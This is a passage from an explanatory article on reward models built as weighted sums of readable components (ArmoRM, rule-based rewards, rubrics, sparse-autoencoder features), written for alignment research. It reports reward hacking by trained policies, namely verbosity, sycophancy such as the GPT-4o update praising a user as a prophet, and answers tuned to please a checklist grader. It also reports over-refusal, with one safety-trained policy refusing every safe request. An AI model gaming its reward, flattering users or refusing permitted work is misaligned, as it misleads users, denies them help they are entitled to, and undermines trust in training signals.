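# Reward Models Built as Sums of Readable Components: How They Are Made, What the Sum Hides and What It Costs

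## What an additive reward model is and what it promises

A reward model is a function that gives a number to an answer. Developers use one to train a language model, which researchers call the policy during training. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score stands in for a person's judgment, because no team of people could read and mark every answer that training produces.

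Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score well on the reward model.

An additive reward model scores components such as correctness, safety and brevity separately, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. A person can then see how much each component added to the total, whereas the usual reward model returns only a single number.

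### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

The training data for an ordinary reward model are comparisons. Each record holds a prompt x, two answers, and a note of which answer a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

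P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the reward model scores answer 1 at 2.0 and answer 2 at 1.0. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers answer 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose answer 1, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose answer 2, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores much harder in the other direction.

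Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. This affects what it means to "explain" a score.

The network that produces r is usually a language model. As Lambert describes it, developers add a small linear layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. The data don't record why the rater chose as they did, and the network doesn't separate the possible reasons.

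With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. A popular algorithm for this step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to one prompt, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, so a component that gives every answer in the group the same score does not affect which answers training favors.

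### Reward hacking

The reward only stands in for what people want, so a policy can raise it without getting better, which is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly, as cases where optimization shifts the policy toward answers that score highly on the training reward while performance on the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, gets worse. Two of their examples are verbosity, where answers grow longer because length correlates with approval, and sycophancy, where answers agree with the user.

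Lambert distinguishes the problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. A policy that exploits its reward also scores better on new prompts, but the measure was never quite right. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded with admiration when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that put too much weight on being supportive can reinforce that kind of answer. With a single-number reward model, a developer would have had trouble seeing that weight before training began.

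### The additive form

The general formula for an additive reward is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · sᵢ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, sᵢ is the score of component i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights may be the same for every prompt or change with the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built from 19 named objectives, whose weights change with the prompt. The weights cannot depend on the answer, however. If the weight on brevity depended on how correct the answer was, brevity's contribution could no longer be read on its own, and the reward would not be additive.

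An additive reward model might score answers to the prompt "How do I descale a kettle?" on accuracy, brevity and completeness, each from 0 to 1. Answer A is accurate but long-winded and skips a step. Answer B is short and covers every step, but gets one wrong.

| Component | Weight | Score of A | Contribution | Score of B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
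| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 0.71 | | 0.75 |

The table shows that B wins by 0.04, losing 0.15 on correctness but gaining 0.09 on completeness and 0.10 on brevity. A developer who thinks a wrong step should count for more can change the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without retraining the components, and A then wins by 0.79 to 0.69.

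Many recent additive rewards take their components from a rubric, a list of written criteria usually specific to one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt asking for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, taking each from a different culture and period, and avoiding irrelevant detail. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the rubric reward as the same weighted sum, with one term for each criterion.

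The details vary between papers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, then divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights, so that rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. It gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

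Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer credit for each fault it avoids, which is equivalent to the pitfall criteria above. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for each fault and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Once the penalties have brought the reward down to 0, another fault does not lower it further, whatever its stated weight, so the reward is strictly additive only between the two limits.

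### Which parts a person can read

Calling an additive reward model "interpretable" can mean that a person understands what each component measures, how its score is produced, or how the scores combine. A person may understand any one of these without understanding the others.

Readers can tell what a component measures if someone described it in advance. The description "names exactly five artifacts" needs no interpretation, and although "honesty" needs a good deal, people can at least argue over what it means. Other components start without a name. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose components are features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then decide what each feature seems to stand for by looking at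 the texts that activate it.

In most additive reward models, nobody can follow how a component's score is produced. A program can count artifacts or words, and anyone can check the program. But ArmoRM's honesty score comes from a linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model. In rubric-based training, the score usually comes from a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Even when the criterion is clearly worded, people can't see how the judge reached its decision, and the judge may credit an answer for something it does not contain.

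The main advantage of the additive form is that it shows how the criteria are combined, but this is easy to lose. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same criteria. Explicit aggregation is the weighted sum above. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria at once, with labels for their importance, and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The criteria are just as readable, but no one can tell how much each counted. The implicit version did best overall in their experiments. They describe fixed weighted sums as more interpretable and easier to control, but also as hard to tune and sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice to practitioners. A sum with prompt-dependent weights falls in between, because a person can print the weights for any prompt but can't see why the network produced them.

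### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

Another way to get reasons out of a reward model is to train an ordinary one and explain it later. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the classic case against this. She argued that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She proposed instead constraining a model's form from the start so that people can understand it, and listed additivity as one possible constraint.

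One of Rudin's examples shows that a weighted sum can be readable without being the calculation that produced the scores it is used to explain. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

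More recent work gives some idea of how large the gap can be for reward models. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a black-box reward model preferred one answer to another. A reason passed the test if adding the quality it cited to the losing answer raised that answer's reward, and removing the quality from the winning answer lowered that answer's reward. Even after training on the results of such tests, the best explainer's reasons passed only 48% of the time, and the best figures on two other reward models were 41% and 45%. GPT-4o without special training scored between 35% and 38%. A developer who relied on these explanations would therefore be relying on reasons that fail the test more often than not, although some of the failures may be due to the rewriting, since it is hard to change one quality of a text and nothing else.

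Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that language models are hard to explain because they weren't trained to make explanations of them valid. For example, a probe can show that a network's internal state contains some information without showing that the network uses it. The paper builds on the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of human-readable concepts and then computes its output from those concepts alone. When that last stage is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the concepts. An additive reward model has the same structure, and its output is a reward.

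Some additive methods explain a reward function but don't produce the reward used in training. *IR³* (2026) describes an additive "scorecard" for finding the features behind reward hacking. The scorecard breaks down a reward function that the researchers reconstructed after training. It can be useful for an audit, but it carries over any error in the reconstruction, which a sum that produced the training reward would not.

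Rudin's argument is also limited here because her strongest evidence comes from structured data, such as a person's age and number of past offenses, where the inputs to the sum are facts that anyone can look up. The inputs to an additive reward are usually the outputs of another neural network, so most of them are not readable, even though the sum is readable by construction.

### The promises

Supporters of the additive form say it lets a person see why an answer scored well, change the weights if the reasons are bad, and catch reward hacking. Wang and colleagues illustrate all three in their ArmoRM paper with an imaginary case in which 40% of a high score is due to helpfulness and 60% to length. A person can see that the reward model may be biased toward long answers, then shift the weight so that the score depends only on helpfulness and padding an answer no longer raises it. Shan and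 Shao likewise give interpretability and controllability as reasons for using rubrics.

The example depends on someone having thought to make length a component. Otherwise, its influence would have been spread through the other scores and would have appeared in the breakdown as things like helpfulness. Adding a length component is also not enough. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, and they had to correct the objectives for it before adding them up. Without that correction, a model with all its weight on "helpfulness" would still have rewarded length.

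Catching reward hacking is the most ambitious of these promises, and the one that adding up component scores helps with least. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that rubrics are more interpretable and controllable than a single overall rating, but point out that a rubric reward is still a proxy. A breakdown can show that the completeness score is rising during training, but a person has to find out by other means whether the answers are more complete or have got worse in some way that no component covers.

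Building or auditing an additive reward model has a natural order. The first step is to choose the components, since a quality that no component scores will not appear in any breakdown of the reward. The next is to check that each component measures what its name suggests and actually affects the total. The builder can then look for interactions, where the value of one component depends on the level of another, and measure how much accuracy the additive form loses compared with an ordinary reward model. Testing has to include training a policy on the reward, because an error that is rare in ordinary answers can become common once the reward favors it. If the sum itself proves to be the weak point, the last step is to change how the components are combined, for example by letting one serious failure cancel the rest of the reward.

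## Building the sum from named attributes, rules and rubrics

To build an additive reward, a developer needs named components, a way to score answers on them, and weights. Developers have divided this work among people, language models and regression in four main ways. The first three date from 2023 and 2024: one uses ratings of general attributes, another uses fixed questions put to a language model, and the third uses safety rules. The fourth uses rubrics written for each prompt. It borrows from the other three and is the usual choice in 2026.

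### Attribute ratings

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM's components from eight public datasets in which raters had scored individual answers on named attributes. They turned these attributes into 19 objectives. Five came from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and five from UltraFeedback, including truthfulness and honesty. Five others concern code, one concerns safety, and three are overall quality scores.

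Nobody designed this list as a whole, and two of its objectives are called "helpfulness". Wang and colleagues kept them separate because different raters had followed different instructions. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. A developer who wants to give helpfulness more weight has to decide which raters' idea of helpfulness to use.

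Wang and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because a comparison throws information away. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 becomes the same record as a pair rated 2 and 3. They rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then trained the scorer in three steps:

1. They took an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and froze it, so that nothing inside it could change.
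2. They ran each prompt and answer through the frozen network and saved its final internal state, which is a long list of numbers.
3. For each objective, they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicted the ratings. Where a dataset had no rating for an objective, the regression skipped it.

All 19 scores are therefore computed from the same internal state of a network already trained to predict what people prefer overall. If that network had learned to favor some irrelevant quality, such as length, several of the scores could easily favor it too.

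A small network called a router then sets the weights. It takes the internal state for the prompt alone and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained it on preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen. The router can give safety a large weight when a request looks dangerous and a small one when the user wants help with algebra.

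Most of the objectives rise with verbosity, and a router that cannot use negative weights has no way to subtract the effect. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each objective before the router saw it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

Here rᵢ is the original score on objective i, and r_verbose is the score on HelpSteer's verbosity objective. The constant λᵢ takes whatever value makes the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. If the router's weights are gᵢ, the final reward is

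R = Σᵢ gᵢ (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose) = Σᵢ gᵢ rᵢ − (Σᵢ gᵢ λᵢ) · r_verbose

The second form gives verbosity an extra weight equal to minus the sum in brackets. This weight will usually be negative, because λᵢ is positive for every objective that rises with verbosity. Suppose the router gives 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness, and their λ values are 0.5 and 0.3. The router's listed weight for verbosity is 0, but the actual weight is −(0.30 + 0.12), or −0.42. Applied literally, the rule also cancels the verbosity objective itself, because only λ = 1 stops a score from correlating with itself. Any weight the router gave to verbosity would then have no effect.

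The hidden weight cancels credit for length in the original scores, so it does not mean that ArmoRM is unfair to long answers. The size of the penalty changes with the prompt because the router's weights do. A developer who moves weight from an objective with a large λ to one with a small λ also weakens the penalty on length, without changing anything labelled as length. The cancellation holds only on average over UltraFeedback, so the correction may be too strong or too weak on other kinds of prompts. Printing Σᵢ gᵢ λᵢ next to the router's weights would show an auditor the size of the penalty for each prompt.

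### Prompted features

A developer can ask a language model to score the attributes instead of collecting ratings. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote 13 questions about an answer, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. A language model replied to each question with a number from 1 to 10, and the prompt described both ends of the scale. For factuality, 1 meant "egregiously incorrect" and 10 meant "fully correct". The answer's length was a fourteenth feature.

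Go and colleagues fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of answers. They first rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's 14 scores from the other's. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred answer from these differences. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the score r. With only 14 weights to fit, the method needed few comparisons. Two models trained on separate data agreed closely when each was fitted on more than about 500 comparisons.

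One example shows what a person can read from the result. The question was what one can create with the Java programming language. The first answer was a sentence saying that Java is for creating applications that run on a computer, and the second was the single word "Robots". With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the first answer gained 0.42 over the second from factuality, 0.23 from detail and 0.17 from helpfulness. It is odd that factuality contributed the most, because people do program robots in Java and "Robots" is not false. The breakdown accurately shows how the total was reached, but GPT-3.5 seems to have given "Robots" a lower factuality score because the answer was thin.

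The weights also depend on which model does the scoring. Go and colleagues fitted weights for the same questions to the same preference data twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
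| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few features, but those few include the most heavily weighted feature in each model. Helpfulness, for example, ranks first with one scorer and ninth with the other. Most of the features correlate positively, so weight can shift from one to another without changing the regression's predictions much. The negative weight on readability is therefore poor evidence that people dislike readable answers.

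The names can mislead too. The feature in the last row was called "fail-to-consider-context" and another was called "biased", but for both, a score of 10 meant that the fault was absent. Someone who saw only the names and the positive weights would conclude that the model rewarded bias.

### Rules

General attributes suit a developer who wants to predict what people like. For safety, the developer often knows exactly what the model should do but has trouble getting raters to apply that standard. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when annotators at OpenAI ranked answers to users who talked about self-harm, some favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting a preference like that usually means collecting new labels.

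The alternative from Mu and colleagues starts from a written policy that sorts requests into three groups. The model should refuse some briefly, decline others with more care (for example, when a user is in distress), and comply with the rest. The researchers broke the policy into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". For each proposition, a judge reads the response, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the score.

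They also grouped propositions into five classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content. They calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaled the results so that the five classes added up to 1. Suppose an ideal refusal must refuse without being judgmental. If the judge gives a 0.9 chance that the answer refuses and a 0.2 chance that it is judgmental, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the chance of refusing is only 0.1, the product is 0.08, so a polite tone adds very little. The total is still a plain sum of features, but within some features the effect of one proposition depends on the others.

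The reward adds between 18 and 23 such features, depending on the type of request, to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a feature and wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, the four were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals, and one answer containing the forbidden material. The policy already determines their order, so nobody had to rank them. For each pair, they minimized the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), which is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher.

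The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which Mu and colleagues used to improve the judge's instructions. On those answers, the smallest judge model they tried was right about the propositions 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

The weights are fitted for one particular helpfulness model, whose scores appear in the loss, so a developer who replaces that model will probably need to refit them. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, spacing them evenly from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied those weights by ten. The resulting policies generally refused more safe requests than the policy trained with fitted weights, although some were safer.

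The main test compared three policies. The first was trained on helpfulness alone, the second also used safety ratings from experienced annotators, and the third used the rules. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Training signal | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
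| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Compared with human ratings, the rules cut wrongful refusals from 15.3% to 3.0% but raised unsafe answers from none to 2.7%. The F1 score, which Mu and colleagues use to rank the policies, treats the two errors alike. By that measure, human safety ratings made the policy worse than no safety training. A developer who thinks an unsafe answer does far more harm than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human ratings. The safety gap was similar on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where 96.0% of answers were safe with the rules and 99.8% with the human ratings.

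The first version of the human-ratings policy refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, only a third of which included a refusal marked as bad. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was enough to cause the refusals. They repaired the data by hand, and the table shows the policy trained on the repaired data. This is an argument for rules, because with them the judge penalizes a needless refusal whenever one appears, regardless of how many examples someone collected.

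### Rubrics

Mu and colleagues warn that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as producing a good essay. Rules also suit expert questions poorly, because what makes an answer good differs from one question to the next. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. The models used the question and a reference answer to write criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up.

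One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. An important one is that it explains why doctors correct only part of the base deficit at first. Discussing what the patient's base deficit indicates is optional. A judge with no medical knowledge could check for the figure of 150, but would need to know the treatment to rate the answer's "correctness" from 1 to 10.

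In symbols, the reward under explicit aggregation is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if not. The model that wrote the rubric also chose each criterion's importance label. Gunjal and colleagues set the weight for each label themselves and did not fit the weights to any preferences, as the builders of the three earlier systems had done.

Dividing by the total weight does not affect training with standard GRPO, because any factor that is constant within a prompt cancels out when the algorithm rescales the group's rewards.

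Implicit aggregation takes fewer judgments than explicit aggregation because the judge rates each answer against all the criteria at once. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so implicit aggregation needed 16 judgments per prompt, compared with about 120 for explicit aggregation.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with explicit and with implicit aggregation. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Implicit aggregation, the better of the two overall, beat a judge that rated answers without any criteria by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes implicit aggregation's lead over explicit aggregation as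 small but consistent.

That is weak evidence against adding up criteria in general. The researchers picked the four weights in this comparison by hand, and better weights might have closed the gap. GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards, so both methods may have learned to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly.

Two of their other experiments suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than the weights. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the HealthBench score, which went from 37.2% to 38.8%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

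Policies trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing them was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it was not. Policies trained on rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. At least in medicine, a developer may therefore be able to ask an expert for one good answer instead of a full list of criteria, with little loss in performance.

### Writing rubrics at scale

Experts still write the rubrics that others treat as the standard, but their work is expensive. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. It also reports that a language model simply told to write a rubric tends to produce criteria too shallow to separate strong answers from weak ones, and sometimes criteria that favor the worse answer. Most methods from 2026 therefore give the model more than the prompt to work from.

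Criteria are often written by comparing two answers. *CDRRM* (2026) has a model write criteria that explain why people chose one answer over the other, and discards rubrics that fail a consistency check. *QUBRIC* (2026) pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from the policy itself, so the criteria address what the policy currently gets wrong. Its instructions also require each criterion to include the facts needed to check it, so that the judge does not have to supply them.

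Other methods start from documents. The pipeline in *ARES* (2026) turns texts from pretraining data into questions, answers and weighted rubrics, and has produced 100,000 such sets in ten domains. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that researches a question and then derives criteria from the evidence it found.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these ideas to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several leading models each drafted criteria after being given an example answer, and a model merged the drafts and removed duplicates. The merging model then compared two very good answers and added criteria for what made them exceptional. For example, a criterion about whether code is correct might become one about how efficiently it handles an unusual input. Without this last step, strong policies would meet almost every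 criterion, and their answers would get nearly the same reward. The reward is still the normalized weighted sum. A program checks criteria such as word counts, and a judge checks the rest.

Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that do well on a checklist.

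The most recent of these pipelines, from October 2026, tests criteria before using them. Tkachenko and colleagues collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, have a model draft five rubrics, and have a judge check every answer against every criterion three times. They call the difference between the two models' pass rates on a criterion the strong-weak edge. If the strong model's answers meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's 30%, the edge is 0.5.

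The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then looks for gaps in it. For example, one model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might not catch, and a second model that has not seen the rubric lists the answer's faults. Any fault the rubric missed becomes a new criterion. Finally, the pipeline deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet. The rest get a weight of 5, 3 or 1, depending on whether the writing model labeled them critical, major or minor.

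The resulting rubrics matched expert rubrics' rankings of answers 9% better than the best rival method did. But relying on the edge assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. If that model also writes longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will have a positive edge and pass that check.

Some rubrics now change while the policy trains. In DR Tulu, a research agent that Wolfe describes, a language model reads the policy's latest answers at each step and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information that no earlier criterion covered, and others penalize bad behaviors the policy has learned. The system drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the most varied scores, along with a permanent initial set. A person can read the reward at any step, but an audit of the whole run would have to cover every version of the rubric.

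Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. They add that companies often document these practices only in part, so outsiders can't tell how many of these systems add up criteria with fixed weights.

### Cost, editing and what stays opaque

| Construction | What people supply | How someone changes it | What stays opaque |
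|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings (ArmoRM) | Some of about 585,000 rated examples, with GPT-4 and other models supplying many of the rest, plus preference pairs for the router | Override the router's weights; a new attribute needs new ratings | How the network arrives at each score, and why the router chose its weights |
| Prompted features | A few hundred comparisons or more | Write a new question and fit the weights again | How the language model arrives at each number from 1 to 10 |
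| Rules | 518 labelled answers, plus the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward | Edit a proposition or the policy, then fit the weights again in minutes | The judge's decisions and the whole helpfulness score |
| Rubrics | A reference answer for each prompt, or nothing | Rewrite a criterion or change its weight | The judge's decisions, and why the writing model chose those criteria |

The newer methods need fewer human labels but cost more to run. ArmoRM produces all 19 scores in one pass through an 8-billion-parameter network, while a rubric may need a separate judgment for every criterion. Rubrics can still be inexpensive. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps on roughly 320 prompts with about seven criteria each.

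Rubrics are also the easiest of the four for an outsider to correct. A physician who has never trained a model can spot a wrong dose in a rubric and correct it. Fixing an error in ArmoRM's correctness score would mean finding the ratings that caused it and refitting the regression.

This advantage shrinks as the collections grow. Medical and writing prompts make up 43% of the 110,000 prompts in RubricHub and average more than 30 criteria each, for a total of at least 1.4 million criteria. At ten seconds each, a person would need about two years of full-time work to read them all once.

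## Building the sum from components learned from preferences

In most of the methods described so far, someone lists the components before looking at which answers people chose. Other builders first extract components from the comparisons, or from a language model's internal states, and then try to find out what each one measures.

One reason to learn the components from preferences is that asking a rater which of two answers is better costs less than asking for ratings of both on five attributes. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets with detailed ratings therefore cover only a handful of attributes, and that language models often supply the ratings. Ordinary comparisons already exist in large numbers. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used about 550,000 of them.

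The other reason is that a list written in advance can miss what people respond to. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones in seven preference datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Few developers would think to put sustainability on a list of attributes, but in another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing it lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points.

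### Sparse autoencoders

The internal state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Any one entry usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading down the list explains little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one that consists mostly of zeros. A common version works like this:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here h is the internal state and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc produces one value for each feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then computes an approximation of the state, ĥ, from the remaining features. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ. Since only K features can be active at once, training favors features that each capture something common and distinct. People can often recognize what a feature captures.

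### SARM

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, a reward model that adds up such features:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

SARM's developers started with Llama-3 models and trained the autoencoder on 50 million passages of web text. Its input was the internal state from halfway up the network, taken only at the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole sentences rather than single words. The developers then discarded the upper half of the network, froze the encoder, and trained the lower half and the weights wᵢ on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

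With the 8-billion-parameter model, SARM's dictionary has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 can be active for any one answer. A full breakdown of one SARM score can therefore have ten times as many lines as one from ArmoRM, which has 19 objectives.

Training the lower half also changes the internal states that the frozen encoder receives. The autoencoder learned its features from the old states, and nothing in the preference training keeps each feature tied to a single meaning. SARM's developers partly addressed this by naming the features only after training. They ran SARM on separate preference data, collected the texts that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to explain what the texts had in common.

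| Name | Weight | One of the texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A chemistry calculation with a boxed result |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | Advice never to ask for sensitive information by email |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of hacking |

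The signs of the weights make sense, but the features' names fit less well than they seem to. The "ethical considerations" feature was also active on a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions, though GPT-4o's explanation reports no clear deviations from the ethical theme. A sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

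A developer can steer SARM by changing a feature's weight. Only answers in which the feature is active get a different score.

SARM's developers tested this on safety. They picked the feature whose activity best separated chosen from rejected answers in a set of safety comparisons, and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers hardly moved as a group. But that group combined bad answers to safety prompts with all answers to other kinds of prompts, so a rise in the scores of the bad safety answers could have been hard to see. The test is therefore weak evidence that the model became better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

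Researchers have published autoencoders for several open models, so builders don't always have to train their own. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a preference model built on ready-made features of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. For a test of truthfulness, its developers looked up public labels for the ten most prominent features and counted four that directly concern whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". *SteerRM* (2026) applies the same idea to an existing reward model. Its developers wrote pairs of answers that differ in format or style, found the features that respond to format, and suppressed them during scoring, without retraining the model.

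### Features of the difference between two answers

Movva and colleagues call their method WIMHF, after their paper's title. They used an OpenAI model to turn each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, and about four are active for each pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of some quality and negative when answer B does.

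To name a feature, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs of answers with large values for that feature and asked what most clearly distinguished the two answers. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted each name better. They kept the name whose judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the correlation was not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features survived.

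They estimated how much each feature matters with a logistic regression:

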